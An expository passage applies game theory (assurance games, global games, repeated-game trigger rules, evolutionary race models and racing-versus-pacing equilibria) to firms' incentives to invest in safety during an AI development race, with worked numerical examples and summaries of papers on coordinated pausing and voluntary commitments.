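If one careless firm spoils the benefit for everyone, a firm that invests loses 2 unless all four rivals do too. It will invest only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all four will. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 80% sure of each one, or about 90% sure if there are nine. In a five-firm industry of this kind, no group smaller than four can tip the rest into investing.

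The airlines fall between these cases, because each careless rival removes a fifth of the value of screening. If a careless rival were certain to send a bomb, just one would remove all of it. Where AI developers fall depends on the danger. If any firm that skimps on safety is almost sure to cause a global catastrophe, precautions are worth little to its rivals. If each careless firm adds a few percentage points of risk, precautions keep most of their value, and a firm may have good reason to invest while several others skimp.

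### When firms are slightly unsure of the payoffs

An assurance game has two equilibria, but Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that only one may remain if each player observes the payoffs with a small error and doesn't know what the other has observed. A game with this kind of uncertainty is called a global game.

In the earlier example, two firms each gain 3 by investing alongside a rival and lose 4 by investing alone. Let the gain be v and the loss be 7 − v, so that v is 3 here. A more dangerous technology might have a higher v. If v is above 7, a firm invests whatever its rival does, and if v is below 0, it skimps whatever its rival does. Between these values, the firms are in an assurance game. Suppose each firm estimates v separately, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and has no other information about it.

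1. A firm with an estimate above 7 invests whatever it expects of its rival.
2. A firm with an estimate of just under 7 thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher than its own as lower. It therefore sees about a one-half chance that the rival is above 7 and will invest. At those odds, investing is better than skimping by about 3.5, so this firm invests too.
3. A firm with a slightly lower estimate can work this out, and it now sees at least a one-half chance that its rival will invest. The argument repeats for lower and lower estimates until it reaches 3.5, where investing and skimping are equally good at even odds.
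4. The same argument works upwards from 0. A firm with an estimate below 0 skimps, a firm just above 0 sees about a one-half chance that its rival will skimp and so skimps as well, and this continues up to 3.5.

The only pattern left is that each firm invests if its estimate is above 3.5 and skimps if it is below. A firm exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to invest or skimp, which is why the reasoning leads to the risk-dominant choice. Carlsson and van Damme proved this for games with two players and two choices, as the errors shrink towards zero.

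With v at 3, both firms skimp, even though each knows that v is well above 0. A firm with an estimate of 3 can't rule out a rival with an estimate of 2.8. That rival couldn't rule out a firm at 2.6, and after fifteen such steps the chain reaches a firm at 0, which would be ready to skimp whatever it expected its rival to do. With smaller errors in the estimates, the chain takes more steps but still reaches 0. But if the loss from investing alone falls from 4 to 2, the cutoff falls to 2.5 and both firms invest.

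With more than two firms, a firm at the cutoff doesn't know how its estimate ranks among the others, so it treats every possible number of investing rivals as equally likely. In the ten-firm industry at the start of this section, it therefore expects an average of 4.5 rivals to invest. Investing breaks even at 5.5, so all ten firms skimp. If one careless firm is enough to spoil the benefit, a firm with four rivals sees only a one-in-five chance that all of them will invest. It needs a 40% chance to invest, so it skimps. It would invest if each additional investor helped equally.

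Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the theory to any number of players and choices. They found that a single outcome still survives, but that it may depend on the exact form of the errors. Morris and Shin had already applied the idea to currency attacks in 1998, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A speculator who sells a currency profits only if enough others sell it too. The theory predicts how the outcome changes with the payoffs, which a model with two equilibria can't do.

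The result fails when firms share public information that is much more accurate than their private estimates. Suppose a government institute publishes an accurate measurement of v. A firm whose own estimate is higher than the published figure will assume that its rival's estimate is probably closer to that figure, and therefore lower than its own. The second step of the argument fails because the firm no longer thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, and both equilibria return. Good public evidence of danger can therefore make investment possible where firms were bound to skimp, but it doesn't guarantee investment, because each firm still needs a reason to expect the other to invest.

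### Agreements that bind once enough firms join

One such reason is an agreement that takes effect only when a minimum number of firms have signed it. A firm can sign without risking being the only one to invest, because if too few others sign, it keeps skimping on safety.

The right minimum depends on the game. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by investing even if everyone else skimps. In the ten-firm industry, k is four because four investing firms earn 21 each, compared with 20 if nobody invests. But the six outsiders then earn 28 each, and none wants to join. A minimum of six works better because once six firms invest, an outsider earns 33 by joining and 32 by staying out, so the other four join voluntarily.

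In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm is tempted to stay out of an agreement however many others join. Suppose a skimping firm gains 4 instead of 2 from each rival that invests, so that skimping always pays 11 more than investing. The smallest worthwhile group is still four firms earning 21 each, but outsiders now earn 36. If the agreement required all ten firms to sign, none would stay out, because each would choose between 45 with the agreement and 20 without it. Any firm could then block the agreement by refusing to sign, or hold out for better terms. The agreement would also need a penalty of more than 11 to stop members from breaking it after signing.

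Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a related agreement for the developers of the most capable AI models. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and would restrict their work only if a model failed. The developer of that model would stop training it, hold back similar models and publish no related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. Work would resume once investigators understood the problem and the developers had adequate safeguards in place.

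Alaga and Schuett described four versions. The first relied on public pressure alone, and the second on a contract between developers with financial penalties. In the third, developers would all hire the same auditor, who would test their models and tell everyone when to pause and resume. The fourth would legally require testing and pausing. They thought the auditor version offered the best balance of benefit and feasibility for now, but wanted the law to require pauses eventually.

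A developer that found a danger could then stop without letting its rivals overtake it. Because one firm's failure would halt the others, each would also have a reason to share safety research that helped its rivals pass. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence yet for these arguments about incentives.

They expected developers to accept an auditor's power over their work only if their main competitors took part, and perhaps not even then. They also warned that one developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. These concerns imply different minimum numbers of participants. An agreement can protect its members' lead by including only the firms close enough to overtake them, but to prevent the harm it must include every firm able to build a dangerous model, including any that expects to gain most by staying out while the others pause.

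Members could also abuse the scheme. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. A developer with a very profitable model might pay the penalty and carry on.

Competition law is another obstacle. European Union law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and American courts may not accept a public benefit as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, and pass warnings through the auditor. This might satisfy the law, but it would remove much of the advantage of a minimum-participation agreement, because a firm would have to commit before it knew whether enough of its rivals would do the same.

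## Can matching rivals' conduct keep safety spending up?

A firm in a prisoner's dilemma may still pay for safety if it expects to face the same rival again, because skimping now could lead the rival to skimp later. Suppose two firms choose in every period whether to invest, and each sees the other's choice before the next period. Let T = 12, R = 10, P = 5 and S = 1, so that skimping is the best choice in any single period.

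Each firm either always skimps on safety or invests in it until its rival skimps and then skimps for good. Game theorists call the second rule a grim trigger.

A firm gives the next period a weight d between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 10 next period is worth 10d today. The weight is below 1 if the firm prefers early profits or if the game might end. If the weight reflects only the chance that the game ends, d is the probability of another period, and the game lasts 1/(1 − d) periods on average.

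Two firms that both follow the trigger rule earn R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A firm that always skimps against a trigger rival earns T once and P from then on, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Investing is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the example, d must be at least 2/7, or about 0.29. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) point out in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* that no other rule can sustain mutual investment at a lower d, because skimping permanently is the harshest punishment available.

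### What repetition does to the threshold

If d is 0.5, the two rules have these total payoffs.

| | Rival invests until the firm skimps | Rival always skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm invests until the rival skimps** | 20 | 6 |
| **Firm always skimps** | 17 | 10 |

This is an assurance game. Without repetition, firms chose between investing and skimping, and skimping was always better. With repetition, they choose between two rules, and the better rule depends on the rival. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the idea to Hobbes and Hume and concludes that repetition transforms the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt, but doesn't solve it. In his example, players have a 60% chance of meeting again, and a player needs to be two-thirds sure of its partner before it will cooperate.

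The belief threshold follows from comparing the rows. Against an always-skimping rival, a trigger firm loses P − S, but it loses this only once, because it skimps from the second period on. Against another trigger firm, it gains (R − (1 − d)T − dP)/(1 − d), which grows as the future matters more. The threshold is therefore

q* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − (1 − d)T − dP)/(1 − d)).

| Weight on the next period (d) | Average number of periods | Belief threshold (q*) |
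|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |

If a firm expects the race to last five periods, investing in safety is worth trying even if it thinks its rival will probably skimp. If it expects only two periods, investing is worth trying only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to invest too. A firm that becomes convinced the race will end soon may therefore stop investing even though its opinion of its rival hasn't changed.

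The first condition, d ≥ 0.29, doesn't contain S. Spagnolo and Blonski object in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that standard models of repeated games ignore what a player gets when others cheat it, and find that cooperation is often implausible once this is included. In the example, the trigger rule is risk dominant only if d is above 6/11, or about 0.55. Between 0.29 and 0.55, mutual investment is an equilibrium, but a firm that thinks its rival equally likely to follow either rule will skimp. If S rises from 1 to 3, the first cutoff stays at 0.29 while the second falls to 0.44. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo derived a stricter cutoff of this kind from general principles in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011). How well it predicts what people do has to be tested in experiments.

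More rivals make the trigger rule riskier if one careless firm can spoil the benefit for everyone. In the model of Vespa and colleagues, if n rivals decide independently, the threshold for each is then the nth root of the two-firm threshold. With d at 0.8, a firm needs to be 18% sure that a single rival will follow the rule, but about 65% sure that each of four rivals will.

### Near and distant prizes

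The repeated game above has the same payoffs in every period. But a technology race may have a large prize at the end, and a firm that skimps on safety early may win it before retaliation has any effect. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled such a race in *To regulate or not* (journal version 2020).

Two teams develop AI over W rounds. In each round they share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe team pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together share it. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that risk. An outside monitor may catch an unsafe team in any round, in which case the team loses its earnings from that round.

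Han and colleagues give the teams three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies what the other team did in the previous round. They simulate a population of 100 players who race in pairs, tend to copy players who earn more, and occasionally try a different strategy at random, rather than calculating a best reply. They then measure the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run. When two strategies compete, this process favours the one that earns more in an evenly split population, which is the test for risk dominance. It therefore favours safety when the belief threshold is below one half.

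The following table gives a team's payoffs with p = 60%, s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1 and no outside monitor. When the prize is near, it is so large that single-round payoffs hardly matter, and the table gives payoffs in units of B/W. When the prize is distant, only single-round payoffs matter.

| Team's strategy | Rival's strategy | Near prize | Distant prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or conditionally safe | Always or conditionally safe | 0.5 | 1 |
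| Always safe | Always unsafe | 0 | 0.6 |
| Conditionally safe | Always unsafe | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Always unsafe | Conditionally safe | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When the prize is near, a conditionally safe team does no better than one that is always safe. It takes one step in the first round while its unsafe rival takes one and a half. It then matches the rival's speed but never catches up, so the rival wins the whole prize. Retaliation can take away only the rival's earnings from single rounds, which are trivial compared with the prize.

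When the prize is distant, a half-step lead is worth almost nothing. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe team loses a little in the first round and then earns as much as the rival does. Two conditionally safe teams each earn 1 a round instead of 0.8. In a very long race, a conditionally safe team's belief threshold is close to zero, compared with 0.83 for a team choosing between always safe and always unsafe.

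For near prizes, Han and colleagues find that two teams are better off both being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, but the population settles on safety only above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where teams race even though they would all gain from safety. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from the others.

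The lower level depends on the model averaging payoffs per round, which makes a prize won in two-thirds of the time count as one and a half times as large. If only the size of the prize mattered, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones whatever the risk of disaster. The model's measure of welfare also includes only the teams' payoffs, not harm to the public.

For distant prizes, the published formulas imply that the population favours conditional safety over constant skimping when p is above 25%, although mutual safety is better for the teams only above 50%. Han and colleagues infer that firms may be too careful in long races and that governments should sometimes encourage them to take risks. But the formulas omit the disaster risk that a conditionally safe team runs when it retaliates. With that risk included, as in the table above, the population would favour conditional safety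 only when p was above 50%, the same point at which mutual safety becomes better for the teams. The supposed excess of caution therefore disappears in this example, as it does in the paper's own extension, in which a disaster ruins both teams.

The finding about near prizes doesn't have this problem, because a team that never wins has nothing to lose in a disaster. In an article for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded from this finding that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate.

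A later evolutionary model, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. Its races last nine rounds on average, so the prize is near, and the prize is worth 100 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for a round. Constant skimping does best when the maximum risk of disaster is 10%, the new strategy does best at 60%, and conditional safety does best at 90%. Two firms that follow the new strategy never invest in safety, because each starts by skimping and then copies the other. Matching a rival's conduct can therefore keep safety spending up only if at least one firm invests first.

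These results also depend on one winner taking the whole prize. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races, because AI development need not be one. If firms that finish second still do well, a race with a near finish would be more like one with a distant prize.

### False alarms

A firm may wrongly think its rival has skimped on safety. For example, it might mistake an unannounced model for a secret attempt to get ahead, or a reorganised safety team for a cut in spending. Under the trigger rule, one such mistake ends safety investment for good.

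Suppose each period of the repeated game brings a 10% chance of a false alarm, after which both firms stop investing. With d at 0.8, the value of mutual investment falls from 50 to about 43, and the belief threshold rises from 0.18 to 0.27. With d at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.66.

*The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that when mistakes are rare and players are patient, one forgiving rule, which starts afresh after both players have defected, does better than the trigger rule unless nearly everyone in the population follows the trigger rule. The forgiving rule punishes for less time, so players must be more patient for it to deter deliberate defection, but it lets cooperation recover after a mistake.

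How a firm forgives makes a large difference. Three possibilities, worked out with the same payoffs, show the difficulty.

1. A firm can copy its rival's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. It then loses only once to a rival that always skimps, so the belief threshold stays at 0.18. But if one of two copying firms misreads the other, it skimps in reply, the other skimps in reply to that, and they go on taking turns. Each earns 6.5 a period on average instead of 10, until another mistake changes the pattern.
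2. A firm can skimp for one period and then invest again whatever its rival has done. Mutual investment is then an equilibrium if d is at least 0.4, compared with 0.29 for the trigger rule, and the false alarms above reduce its value only from 50 to 48. But a rival that always skimps can exploit the firm every second period, which raises the belief threshold from 0.18 to 0.67.
3. A firm can go back to investing once the rival has made amends by investing through a period in which the firm skimps. This keeps the threshold at 0.18 and ends the quarrel after one period. The rival will accept these terms if d is at least 0.44, but only if it knows that it appeared to skimp.

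Unconditional forgiveness solves the problem of mistakes but makes a firm easier to cheat. Making amends avoids that weakness, but it requires firms to know how their conduct looks to each other.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, propose Payback, a strategy similar to tit-for-tat that, unlike tit-for-tat, can be sustained in equilibrium. In their reanalysis of an experiment with random errors, Payback accounts for most of the evidence previously credited to tit-for-tat. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, describes a strategy of cooperating after mutual cooperation, defecting after mutual defection and choosing at random when the players' actions differed. He shows that an equilibrium of this kind survives imperfect monitoring when d exceeds the stricter cutoff of Blonski and colleagues, which is 0.55 in the example. Firms that can't observe each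 other's conduct accurately may therefore need a higher d as well as a more forgiving rule.

### When the end is in sight

The trigger rule fails if both firms know which period will be the last. Neither firm can punish the other after that period, so both skimp on safety in it. In the period before, each firm knows that its rival will skimp next whatever it does now, so it skimps then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

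Firms in a technology race rarely know when it will end, but safety investment will still collapse if both know that from some date the rest of the race will be too short to sustain it. They will skimp from that date, which removes the reason to invest just before it, and so on back to the start. If they can't predict when this final sprint will begin, its arrival has the same effect as the end of the game. The relevant d is then the chance that the sprint won't begin before the next period, which may be much lower than the chance that the race will still be going.

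*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a solution by treating the trigger rule as a single mode of conduct. A player chooses how reliably to follow the rule, and that reliability applies in every period. The player can't plan to follow the rule perfectly until the last period and then break it, because lower reliability at the end means lower reliability from the start. Under this assumption and the payoffs used here, full reliability is a best reply in any game of two or more periods.

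This may describe a firm whose safety procedures are hard to switch off or whose staff would resist a sudden change, but it fits poorly when managers can see that the race is about to end and order staff to speed up. A firm that wants its rival to keep investing in safety until late in the race therefore has some reason to make its own procedures hard to abandon.

### Punishment that endangers everyone

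A firm that retaliates against a careless rival by becoming careless itself adds to the danger. The payoffs include some of this added danger, since a firm's own exposure to disaster lowers P. But lowering P at first makes mutual investment easier to sustain, because punishment hurts the rival more and a trigger firm loses less by having invested in the first period. If P falls from 5 to 2, the lowest workable d falls from 0.29 to 0.2, and with d at 0.5 the belief threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.14.

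But if P falls below S, a firm is better off investing alone than carrying out its threat to skimp too. A rival that knows this can skimp without fearing retaliation. Matching therefore works best when a race is bad for both firms but still better for each than being the only one to invest in safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when a threat to race is credible under a shared risk of disaster.

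Even a credible threat can do harm, because P doesn't include what the public loses. When a false alarm sets off retaliation, two firms that both wanted to invest may expose millions of people to a danger neither intended. A better punishment would hurt the firm that skimped on safety without causing other firms to cut their own safety spending.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such a punishment to the race model with a near prize. Before the race, each team can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if both agree. If a team then breaks its promise, either the other team or an outside institution can slow it down, though the other team loses some speed by doing so. Teams that never committed aren't punished.

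The model has five strategies. A team can commit and keep its promise, with or without punishing a rival that cheats. It can also commit and cheat, or make no commitment and be either always safe or always unsafe. A team willing to commit but without a partner develops unsafely, so a rival gains no head start by refusing to commit.

This removes the main weakness of conditional safety when the prize is near, where the careful team fell behind in the first round before it could respond. Teams that want to be safe now identify each other before they start. The remaining danger is that a team promises safety and then cheats, which the penalty has to address.

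Han and colleagues find that openly unsafe teams dominate when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risks, the dominant teams are those that commit to safety and punish any that break the commitment. At high risks, teams are safe without a commitment. When every unsafe team could be punished, whether or not it had made a commitment, effective punishment that took little from the punisher produced more safety at low risks than was best for the teams. Han and colleagues regard this as over-regulation, although their judgement again leaves out harm to the public.

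The effect of punishment depends heavily on how much it slows the punisher. In the model, an unsafe team moves at speed 1.5 and a safe one at speed 1. If punishment takes 1 from the cheat's speed and 0.3 from the punisher's, the cheat slows to 0.5 and the punisher to 0.7, so the punisher can overtake it. If punishment takes 1 from both, the punisher stops and the cheat wins. Cheats appear in the simulations when punishing slows the punisher this much, but unsafe development is still less common in most of the dilemma zone than it is without commitments.

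An institution can punish cheats without slowing itself down, because it isn't in the race. When it cuts a cheat's speed by 1, the results are similar to those when rivals can punish with little loss of speed. When it cuts the speed by only 0.5, the cheat still moves as fast as a safe team and keeps its early lead, so the commitments don't prevent as much unsafe development.

The model assumes that someone notices a broken promise after a single round and can slow the cheat down. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the commitments and that damage to a cheat's reputation might serve as a punishment. But a fine might not deter a firm close to a very large prize, so the penalty would have to take away something the firm needs to finish, such as computing power or permission to release its product.

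## How much risk makes restraint an equilibrium in a race?

Restraint can be an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is large enough relative to the profit growth that firms give up by holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh derive this threshold. Amodei had called that month for AI companies to pace frontier development, and Fudenberg and Koh study when firms that care only about profit would do so without government intervention.

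Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). They can change speed at any moment, and each sees the other's capability immediately. Racing adds one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot strike while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time. It never falls as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it does not depend on the follower's capability.

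Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. If both race, profits grow at a − b. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, profits grow at g(a − b) and there is no risk. Development costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at rate r, which must be larger than a − b.

Capability already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger comes only from development, and a firm that stops can't start again.

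### Racing and pacing

The racing strategy is to always go at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on a firm's position. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, which adds nothing to the hazard and stops a rival from gaining a lead by breaking away. A leader either keeps racing or slows down to let the follower draw level, whichever leaves it better off. Firms that are tied race up to the threshold, pace along it, and pause if they are moderately far above it. If they are too far above it, they race forever, because waiting for safety would take too long and be dangerous throughout.

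To compare the strategies, the paper uses the effective hazard, h. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may grow during the race. For each unit of current profit, two tied firms on the threshold can then expect

1 / (r − g(a − b)) from pacing forever, and

1 / (r − (a − b) + h) from racing forever.

The paper's first theorem gives two cutoffs for h. The second column of the table applies them to the paper's example, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5.

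| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Can't last |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

A firm that abandons joint pacing and races forever earns at least as much as it would if both firms raced, because its rival can at best keep level with it. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm will break away. The lower cutoff is the value of h at which the two are worth the same, (1 − g)(a − b), which is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing together.

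The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will always race. By slowing down, the leader avoids the hazard h but gives up growth of (1 − g)a, so it gains if h is above (1 − g)a, at least until the rival catches up. The cutoff doesn't depend on b because the rival's progress does the same damage whether or not the leader slows down.

Only a leader can reduce the danger in this way. If a tied firm or a follower slows down alone, it loses ground while its rival keeps advancing the frontier. So even above the upper cutoff, no firm holds back unconditionally, whereas the states in the Safe Harmony of Roussel and colleagues held back whatever their rivals did. A leader paces against a racing rival only while it has a lead. The theorem compares only these two strategies, so it doesn't rule out other equilibria at high risk.

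The cutoffs are growth rates, so they can be high for a fast-growing industry. Suppose that a year of racing would multiply a firm's profits by about 2.7 if its rival stood still (a = 1), that its rival's racing undoes most of this gain (b = 0.8), and that safety advances at half speed. The cutoffs are then 0.1 and 0.5 a year. With a constant hazard, pacing becomes an equilibrium when racing carries a 10% annual chance of disaster, but racing also remains an equilibrium until that chance reaches 39%.

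If b were 0.5 instead, pacing would need an annual chance of 22%. Stronger competition for the same customers therefore makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because firms that mostly take business from each other gain little if they all race, but it doesn't make racing any less stable. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), says users can switch between ChatGPT and Claude fairly easily, which suggests b is large. But he also expects most users to manage with models well short of the best. For that part of the market, a and b would both be small, and both cutoffs would be low.

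### A slowdown that the rival may not return

Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the paper's example, r is 3 and the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, at a rate that makes h equal 0.9. Two tied firms on the threshold would earn 0.4 per unit of current profit by pacing and 0.3448 by racing.

Now suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 units behind. If the leader paces, the follower needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. If the follower will keep racing after it catches up, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing on, so the short period of safety isn't worth the lost lead. If the follower will instead pace once it has caught up, the paper's formulas give the leader 0.3699 for the same slowdown.

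These payoffs imply a belief threshold, though the paper doesn't calculate one. If the leader can't tell which kind of follower it faces, slowing down is the better choice when it sees more than a 17% chance that the follower will pace. With a lead of 0.2, the threshold rises to 48%. With a lead of 0.3, racing on is better than slowing down at once even if the follower is certain to pace, because the catch-up takes too long. At this level of risk, then, a narrow lead favours restraint, contrary to the common assumption that a firm with a comfortable lead is best placed to slow down.

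How early the firms begin also matters. If the two firms in the example were tied about 0.65 units above safety, pausing and racing would be equally good. The hazard there is about 4.2, far above the effective hazard at the start of the race, but safety would need 1.3 units of time to catch up, and the firms would probably not survive the wait. If the gap were any larger, they would keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

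### Faster safety, higher risk and more patience

The paper's first proposition shows that three changes favour pacing: faster progress in safety, a higher hazard at any given distance above the safety level, and a lower discount rate. Each can only widen the range in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is one.

When safety advances faster, racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, which makes racing safer. But firms that pace also give up less growth, and this opposing effect is at least as large. Suppose a, b and r are as before and the hazard rises by 4.8 for each unit of distance above safety. With g at 0.5, h is 0.73, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. With g at 0.9, h falls to 0.2018, but the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Because h is now above both cutoffs, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

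Even very fast safety progress may not be enough to rule out racing, however. With these payoffs, racing remains an equilibrium at g = 0.5 unless the hazard rises by more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. This threshold falls only to 4 as g approaches 1, when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

Patience matters because the hazard grows as a race goes on, and a patient firm gives more weight to later dangers. In the example with h at 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises h to 1.26, above the upper cutoff. If the hazard were the same at every distance above safety, patience would make no difference.

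### When firms respond to past conduct

In the equilibria described so far, a firm's speed depends only on the current levels of capability and safety. Game theorists call these Markov perfect equilibria. The paper also considers subgame-perfect equilibria, in which a firm can respond to anything that has happened, as long as each firm's strategy remains a best reply after every possible history.

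At low risk, firms won't pace forever even if they can base their choices on past behavior. A firm can still guarantee itself the racing payoff, so it will stop pacing whenever racing pays more. By the second theorem, if h is below the lower cutoff and r + h is greater than (a² + b²)/(a − b), the firms race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold. With a = 2 and b = 1, r + h would have to be greater than 5. The example's discount rate of 3 is too low for that, so the theorem doesn't rule out partial or temporary restraint in the example.

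If r is greater than a and g is greater than one half, the same theorem limits how likely any equilibrium is to end in disaster by a given date. The proof starts from the payoff that a firm can guarantee itself by pausing. Its rival may then take the lead, but the rival also loses everything in a disaster, so it has its own reasons to be careful, which protects the firm that paused. Each firm can count on the other to reason this way later, which raises the payoff that both can guarantee themselves now. An equilibrium that was too likely to end in disaster by the given date would give the firms less than this guaranteed payoff. The example narrowly fails these conditions because its g is exactly one half.

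Memory can also make possible an agreement that benefits the firms while endangering everyone else. The second proposition assumes that the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, that the firms are sufficiently patient, and that r + h is less than a. The firms can then take turns, with one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. If a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5, h = 0.6 and r = 1.2, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm and taking turns is worth more than 5. Each firm would rather wait for its next turn than set off a permanent race. But the racing firm exceeds the safety threshold, which never happens under pacing. Evidence that two AI companies are cooperating therefore wouldn't show that they are cooperating on safety.

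The third proposition gives conditions under which two tied firms can pace forever if and only if each prefers pacing to mutual racing at every level of capability they will reach. They sustain pacing with a grim trigger, the threat to race forever if either firm departs from the agreed path. The profit functions can take almost any form, provided that a firm's own capability raises its profits at a proportional rate of at least a and its rival's capability never raises them. The hazard must also never exceed (1 − g)a, however far the leader gets above safety.

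The threat to race is credible when the hazard is below the limit, because a firm whose rival is racing then does best to race too. At higher hazards, a firm that happened to be ahead might prefer to slow down. Pacing could still continue, since it relies only on a follower's willingness to catch up, and catching up is never dangerous in this model. In a real industry it probably would be dangerous, because a second firm rushing towards the frontier could have an accident of its own.

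### More than two firms

The theorems cover only two firms. If each extra rival reduced a firm's profits at the same rate b, extending the reasoning to n firms would give a lower cutoff of (1 − g)(a − (n − 1)b) and leave the upper cutoff at (1 − g)a. Pacing would then be an equilibrium at lower risks than with two firms. But this is an extrapolation, and such an equilibrium could be hard to reach because one racing firm is enough to take the frontier above safety.

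*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that more competitors make restraint less attractive. In its model, AI labs compete for a commercial prize, and each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI systems more capable. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. The required reduction rises with the number of labs, because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from which it could take the prize.

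| Number of labs | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% a month | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% a month | 95% | 81% |

These figures illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a published scenario and chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three labs would spend 50%. The table also assumes that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may spend a smaller share on capability as more labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

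A rule that set the same share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one lab adopted that share, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. A voluntary agreement would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This would be true even if racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

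No level of risk makes the jointly best pace an equilibrium in Gan's model, but a moderate risk is enough in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The main reason is that Gan's labs choose their shares once and can't respond to each other. In the other model, when one firm starts racing, its rival immediately does too, so the first firm never gains a lead. The number of firms may therefore matter less than whether each can see a rival speed up and respond in time.

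### Safety that somebody has to pay for

Safety improves at a fixed speed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and neither firm pays for it or can slow it down. If firms had to fund safety work themselves, each would be tempted to free-ride on the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this problem among AI developers.

Free-riding of this kind would lower g, which makes pacing harder to sustain, by the first proposition. In the earlier illustration, a fall in g from 0.9 to 0.5 was enough to make racing an equilibrium again. Racing could also have an opposite effect if safety and speed drew on the same budget, as they do in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A firm that raced would then spend less on safety and make the race more dangerous for itself, though no theorem shows which effect is larger.

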